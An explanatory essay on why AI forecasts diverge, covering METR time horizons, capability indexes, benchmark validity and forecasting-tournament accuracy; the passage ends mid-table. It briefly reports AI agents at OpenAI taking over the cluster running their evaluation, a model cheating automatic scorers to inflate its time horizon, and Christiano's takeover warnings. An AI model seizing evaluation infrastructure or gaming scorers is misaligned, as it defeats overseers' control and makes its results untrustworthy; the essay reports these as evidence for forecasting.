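# What is already happening in AI, what is still to come, and why forecasts of the future diverge

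## The difference between what is happening and what is still to come

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at future dates and how their spread will affect work, politics and human safety. Forecasters start from current records of scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, company spending on computing, and how much work company staff hand over to AI. Most of these records go back only a few years. The people who extend them into the 2030s include academic computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and researchers at small nonprofits. Some expect systems more able than any human expert within a year or two, while others expect gradual economic change over decades.

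Two people can draw such different conclusions while agreeing about much else. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported far more agreement than he had expected. But the two guests disagreed about how likely it is that, before 2029, AI systems will speed up AI research so much that they surpass every human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil argued that the existing evidence is too thin to justify high confidence in such a feedback loop, and did not cite competing test results.

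In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply around the time that AI automates AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known opposing essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute, also in April 2025. They place AI alongside electricity and the internet and expect its effects to be large but gradual. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

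### Four kinds of statement

Arguments between such people run together four kinds of statement: observations, estimates of the present, trend continuations and forecasts of a break in trend.

An observation records something that has happened and that someone else could check. One example is a model's score on a fixed test. Another is an incident that Christiano (2026) analyses at length in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Observations often establish less than they seem to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, polled and interviewed staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Those who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian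 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their answer is an observation, but it doesn't establish that they get 12 times as much done, because the informal poll had no comparison group doing the same work without AI.

The productivity claim is an estimate of the present. It is already true or false, but the available data only partly settle it. Sometimes the missing data exist but are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at the company was about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. In other cases, the problem is measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant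 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. As that happens, researchers have to estimate answers that they used to get from test scores.

A trend continuation is a forecast that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has so far. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example from 2025 in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. The length of task that AI systems could complete had been doubling every seven months, and at that rate they would complete month-long projects by the end of the decade. Using only the trend from 2024 and 2025, when the doubling time was four months, moved that date to 2027. A trend continuation can also predict dramatic change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extended a chart of how far Anthropic had automated its research tasks, and the line reached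 what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The calculation doesn't include any speedup from the automation itself.

Someone who forecasts a break in trend expects the underlying process to change, so that past rates no longer apply. For example, Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, lists a speed-up from AI-driven research as a reason to expect earlier dates, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 as a reason to expect later ones. Because past rates alone cannot show that they are about to stop applying, the forecaster has to describe a mechanism for the change and find evidence for it.

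Whether a forecast continues the present trend or breaks from it depends on which quantity the forecaster extends. Suppose that progress has recently doubled in speed. Extending the new speed gives steady growth at twice the old rate, while assuming that the speed will keep doubling gives growth that soon exceeds anything seen before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Someone can accept that progress has doubled in speed without accepting that the acceleration will compound.

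| Claim made in 2026 | Who reported or made it | Kind | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the cluster running their evaluation | Christiano | Observation | Logs and incident records that outsiders can inspect |
| Many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day | Mother Jones | Observation | Usage and billing records |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR | Estimate of the present | Comparable scores over several years, and a check that the scores track real ability |
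| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | Trend continuation | A measure whose meaning stays fixed, and reasons to think the causes of past growth will last |
| Superintelligence arrives within a year if acceleration compounds | Cotra | Break in trend | Data on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one |
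| Out-of-control AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 | Christiano | Break in trend | Evidence of rapid capability gains, of what such agents would pursue, and of how well people could stop them |

The claims in the lower rows may still be true, but evidence for them is harder to get. A stronger observation near the top only partly supports a claim near the bottom, because that claim also depends on further assumptions. The last row requires the most assumptions, because an AI system could become able to overthrow a government and never attempt it, or attempt it and fail.

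### One sentence, several claims

"AI is already improving itself" can express any of the four kinds of claim. As an observation, it means that researchers at AI companies use AI to do part of their work. As an estimate, it means that AI progress is now faster than it would be without that help. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished these two in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". As a trend continuation, it means that AI will do a growing share of the research. As a forecast of a break, it means that AI systems will soon build their successors alone, each generation faster than the last.

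When people say that AI is improving itself, some mean that it helps researchers work faster, which is easy to defend, and others mean that it will lead to runaway growth, which is the alarming claim. They can argue at length without addressing each other's position. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Naam argues against runaway growth but grants at the start that AI is already helping to improve itself, so more examples of AI-written code don't rebut him. Critics make the reverse mistake just as often when they show that no AI system has yet built its successor unaided and take this to refute the much weaker claim that AI has made researchers faster.

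Commenting on Anthropic's chart of research automation, Narayanan made finer distinctions between delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making progress faster, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each step can occur without the next. A researcher may delegate an experiment and still spend the day checking it. A laboratory may automate every task that anyone can write down and still wait for people to do the work between tasks, which Narayanan expects to remain essential because it is hard to formalise. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would dispute that expectation for sufficiently advanced systems, but they could accept the distinctions.

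Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* in a personal capacity, draws a coarser distinction, between "weak" and "strong" recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to its own further production. He considers using AI to improve AI a longstanding practice in the field, and would place legal limits only on AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. The distinction matters for policy because a law against "self-improvement" in the broad sense would forbid ordinary engineering.

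### What the milestones mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most or all cognitive work at human level, but published definitions differ enough to change the forecast date of its arrival by years. OpenAI's definition, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Alexander's is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A system that could not do physical work, such as repairing a roof, might meet Alexander's definition, but whether it met OpenAI's would depend on how much economically valuable work is physical.

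Strong AGI is a higher bar. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly defined it in Asterisk as AI systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor consider any form of AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so they doubt that a laboratory could complete one without long experience in the outside world. Superintelligence is a higher bar still, meaning AI far more able than the best humans in almost every domain.

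Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case. The Indian Express, for example, defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

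An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but permanently lose all say over their affairs would therefore qualify. Public warnings often leave the intended outcome unclear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces an exchange about Lifland's remark that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a milder, gradual loss of influence. Mowshowitz also lists different events that people mean by AI "timelines", which could be years apart. They include the first system with a given ability, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

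Clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement, however. In an earlier dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil agreed on a milestone, the point at which AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, but their median estimates for reaching it were 4, 13 and 40 years.

### Probabilities, medians and scores

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, with a deadline and a way to tell whether the event has happened. Alexander put the chance of AGI, in his sense, at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is 2034, so he thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never. Reporting only the median omits most of his forecast, including the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

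A scenario's timeline can differ from its writers' median forecasts. *AI 2027* describes strong AGI in 2027, but when it appeared, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He also says that specific detail makes any scenario more useful to think with but less likely to come true as written.

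Many warnings don't include a probability. Christiano's claim that AI agents "could" try to overthrow a government in 2027 would not be proved wrong if none tried. Elsewhere he is more exact, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Nobody can score that forecast unless people do build AI that way.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, about four in five occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

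Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. The eight contribute 0.04 each and the two misses 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25. Being certain of all ten would score 0.20, worse than saying 80%, because each miss contributes 1. Calibration is only part of skill, since a forecaster who gave 95% to the eight events that happened and 5% to the other two would score 0.0025.

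The same arithmetic shows that the outcome in 2029 will be weak evidence of whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. I count Kokotajlo's "above 50%" as 55%. If no intelligence explosion has happened by then, his forecast scores about 0.30 and Erdil's 20% scores 0.04. If one has happened, the scores are about 0.20 and 0.64. Either result would favour one forecast, but events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance still happen one time in five. Judging calibration requires many resolved questions, which forecasters can accumulate only on shorter-term and more ordinary events than an intelligence explosion.

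## What can be measured about AI today

Every forecast starts from a measure of what AI can do now, and an error in that measure affects every later date in the forecast. Researchers rely mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish, and on capability indexes, which combine a model's scores on many tests into one number. The time horizon has been more influential. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

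### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks from software engineering and research, and later expanded the set to 228. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure and reanalyse its results.

METR writes tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. It then times software engineers as they attempt each task, usually about four times in total. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable timings, often because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

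Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times without help. The scorer records success or failure and ignores how long the model took. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α reflects the model's ability. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β.

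The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80%. Suppose β is 0.7 and a model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take engineers eight hours. The formula then gives it about an 80% chance on two-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 32-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is about two. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely.

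Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's results. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and its GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, which means that it would complete about half of the tasks that resemble METR's and take an engineer 12 hours. It does not mean that Opus 4.6 works for 12 hours at a stretch, or that it can do whatever an engineer does in a day and a half.

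### Where the method reaches its limit

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails, and it has few left. METR could say only that the 50% horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the upper end of the estimate depends largely on the model's results on a few tasks.

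The interval for Opus 4.6 was already 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the times humans need for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. METR acknowledged the problem early and described its expanded task set as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report*. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

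Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

Cheating is a further problem, which longer tasks alone would not solve. A model can sometimes satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ because METR scored the runs in which the model cheated in different ways, and counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

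METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026, in the capability update by Kinniment and colleagues. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks can test more capable models on a wider range of work, but the results depend more on estimated human times and on people's judgement of quality, which are harder to verify than measured times and automatic scores.

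### How much the human times matter

METR's time horizon calculation treats the time people take on each task as exact, although people differ in speed and some fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

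A constant proportional error cancels out in comparisons between models. If METR's engineers all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between two models' horizons would stay the same. The error would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the human times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and the chart would understate growth.

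METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead, they found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases that look identical on METR's chart. For tasks longer than METR's current ones, difficulty might level off again or rise unusually steeply.

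### How an index combines many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links old and new benchmarks so that models can share one scale even if they never took the same test. The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In simplified form:

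expected score = S(k × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. S is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the available scores at once. For example, if an old model scores 50% on an old test, and a newer model scores 95% on that test and 40% on a harder one, the newer model connects the two tests. Epoch can then place a third model that took only the harder test on the same scale as the old model.

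The index smooths out the peculiarities of single tests and still works for models that score near the maximum on older ones. Its disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the result has no natural unit. Epoch's tables put GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. These scores show that Astra is the strongest of the three on the included tests, but they do not establish that the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a bigger advance in ability than the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra.

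Nobody knows whether a point on an AI benchmark always represents the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) considers this a problem for every measure of AI progress. On a test of scientific breakthroughs, for example, the first few per cent could matter more than all the rest, because any success at all would transform science and a higher success rate would add comparatively little. Lewis concludes that benchmarks can be used to rank models roughly, but not to settle whether AI is accelerating.

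Expressing ability in hours may not avoid this objection, even though an hour has a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an abstract ability score for each model, similar to Epoch's, and after rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track much the same abstract ability as an index does, with hours as convenient labels. I think Lewis's argument is strong against claims such as "twice as capable", but weaker against the claim that scores on a fixed scale have started to rise faster. Anyone can check that claim, although it is still unclear what the faster rise means for ability in general.

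How fast AI appears to be improving also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

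### Whether a test measures what people take it to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. A test can give the same result every time and still lack it. A well-documented recent failure is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies long used to compare coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% (about 82) had checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

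Faulty checks make a model look worse than it is, while prior exposure to the problems makes it look better. Nobody can simply correct for these errors, because exposure differs between models. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI deliberately audited the problems that were hardest for models, so the audit does not show that most of the benchmark is broken. But once the best models solve most of the sound problems, much of what remains is faulty, and small differences between top scores are little evidence of differences in coding ability.

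Even a sound test can give one model two very different scores, depending on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting, and people can solve all of them. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

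Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models are tested under the same conditions, and the foundation treats it that way. The higher one is better evidence of what a customer could achieve with Astra and OpenAI's own tools. Anyone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would mistake a change of harness for progress in the model.

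The gap between tests and ordinary work is harder to quantify. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Office work often depends on other people, its goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the company's own research, where some of these complications apply. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

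Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of just over two hours, far below the 12 hours or more that METR's tests gave the best models in the first half of the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes data of this kind from OpenAI and Google as proof that benchmark-based charts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and he argues that the gap is widening.

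The comparison is less exact than he suggests. METR and OpenAI tested different models, OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, and researchers may give agents a different mix of work as the agents improve. Still, those differences alone probably don't explain a gap this large, and the gap is consistent with the weak results on METR's judgement tasks. OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress extends beyond benchmarks, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

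### Models that the public cannot use

Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models but omits some releases when METR is short of staff time. Companies train and use stronger models before they release them, so public records lag behind the most advanced systems.

Leaving out unreleased models can change a conclusion as well as a date. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when METR examined Anthropic's data in autumn 2026, it saw scores for three internal models that were better than any public model's. Anthropic had published an estimate that its models were improving about 1.7 times as fast as before. Including unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating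 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the internal scores matter more than this small change suggests. The internal models kept improving at the faster rate, which makes it hard to attribute the rise to a single jump, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still read the data that way.

Companies have reasons to present such figures selectively, because a high rate of progress attracts investors and a low one can postpone safety obligations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was working on its estimate. It had also committed to stronger precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it then gave METR 11 weeks to check. METR estimated that the pace had about doubled,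 which was close enough to the threshold to put the company's statement in doubt.

Even with this check, readers have to rely on trust. METR saw internal test scores and training data, conducted about 15 interviews, and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, but Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Readers can still examine METR's stated reservations. The tests behind the estimate favour tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

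OpenAI published a chart of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), and included an internal model it had not yet released. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data and divide text into units differently. The chart also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, although METR's 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between them. Perplexity therefore did not reflect most of the improvement that users would have noticed.

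### What is firm and what is in dispute

The upward trend in measured AI performance is well established. Scores have risen on METR's tasks, on Epoch's index and in OpenAI's records of its own work, and flaws in one of these measures would not explain the rise in the others.

The evidence is firm that, in self-contained software work, the best models have gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take several hours. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is about 80 times GPT-4's 4 minutes, and less than three years separate the two models. If METR's human times were all wrong by the same factor, this ratio would not change. Even the lowest of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol is far above anything METR measured in 2024.

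The exact rate is in dispute. When METR moved to a larger task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the change to new tasks of slightly different difficulty, so the measured rate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. For the newest models, the confidence intervals are so wide that the chart alone cannot show whether growth has recently sped up. Evidence of a recent speedup comes mainly from indexes and from one company's internal data.

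People disagree most about what the figures mean for work in general. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, how long a task takes a person was a poor predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. METR had found the same for tasks that involve understanding video. A model may fail at one such task that takes a person five minutes and succeed at another that takes a day, so a 12-hour horizon in software does not imply a similar horizon in law, sales or nursing.

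## How accurate short-range AI forecasts have been

Enough AI forecasts made one to three years ahead have reached their deadlines to check their accuracy. Most forecasters correctly expected AI systems to improve, but many misjudged the speed, some expecting faster progress than occurred and others slower, which suggests that present trends are not easy to predict.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecast accuracy, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts, most of whom studied existential risks at universities, laboratories and think tanks. Participants answered questions ranging from AI test scores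 in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

The tournament had four stages. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own groups. In the later stages, the two groups debated each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The Forecasting Research Institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. Because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy about extinction, it offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well. Even so, few participants changed their minds. In the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it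 at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

### What the 2025 scoring found

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

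On AI, both groups expected less progress than occurred. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
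| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, for Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. One such miss is weak evidence of a mistake. Four are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent misses would be, because the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models probably explains most of them.

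The experts made smaller errors than the superforecasters on AI, but they were not more accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster technical change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

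FRI also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. FRI attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The comparison suggests that forecasters need a good reason to depart from a trend, but it covers all 38 questions, so it does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

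Forecasters underestimated AI between 2021 and 2023, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters had thought scores as high as the actual ones very unlikely. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' predictions were better calibrated, but superforecasters' were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

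### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100 to see whether better short-range forecasters expected more or less danger in the long term. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Among the participants as a whole, accuracy about events was not associated with higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, which weakens an argument on each side. Someone who fears AI might argue that the experts, who gave higher estimates of that risk, deserve more trust about it because they came closer on the Olympiad. Someone less worried might cite an earlier result from the same tournament, that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but skill at predicting opinions may not carry over to predicting events.

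But the sample is too limited to rule out a link. Even with complete data from all 169 people, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so FRI could easily have missed a weak relationship. Participants' scores were also close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The questions ranged from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, so a person's total score is a poor guide to their judgement about AI.

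The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement noted from the full report that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. FRI concludes only that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe. In a separate 2023 project, FRI asked worried and sceptical forecasters to find questions resolving by 2030 that would do more to change their minds.

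### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was almost five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

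The percentages make the result look more surprising than it was, though. A reader commented on the article that the set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. Experts did underestimate progress here, but the test is too small to measure by how much.

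The panel's next miss concerned METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Some of the progress the panellists were forecasting may already have happened in unreleased models.

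The median expert expected the horizon to more than double, from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. That matches the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, though panellists may or may not have extrapolated from it. The faster trend that began in 2024, with a doubling time of four months, would have given about 6.4 hours.

A larger group did better on the benchmarks of 2025. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom it recruited through social media and its newsletter. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model where it scored highest. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

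| Quantity | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Ranges containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
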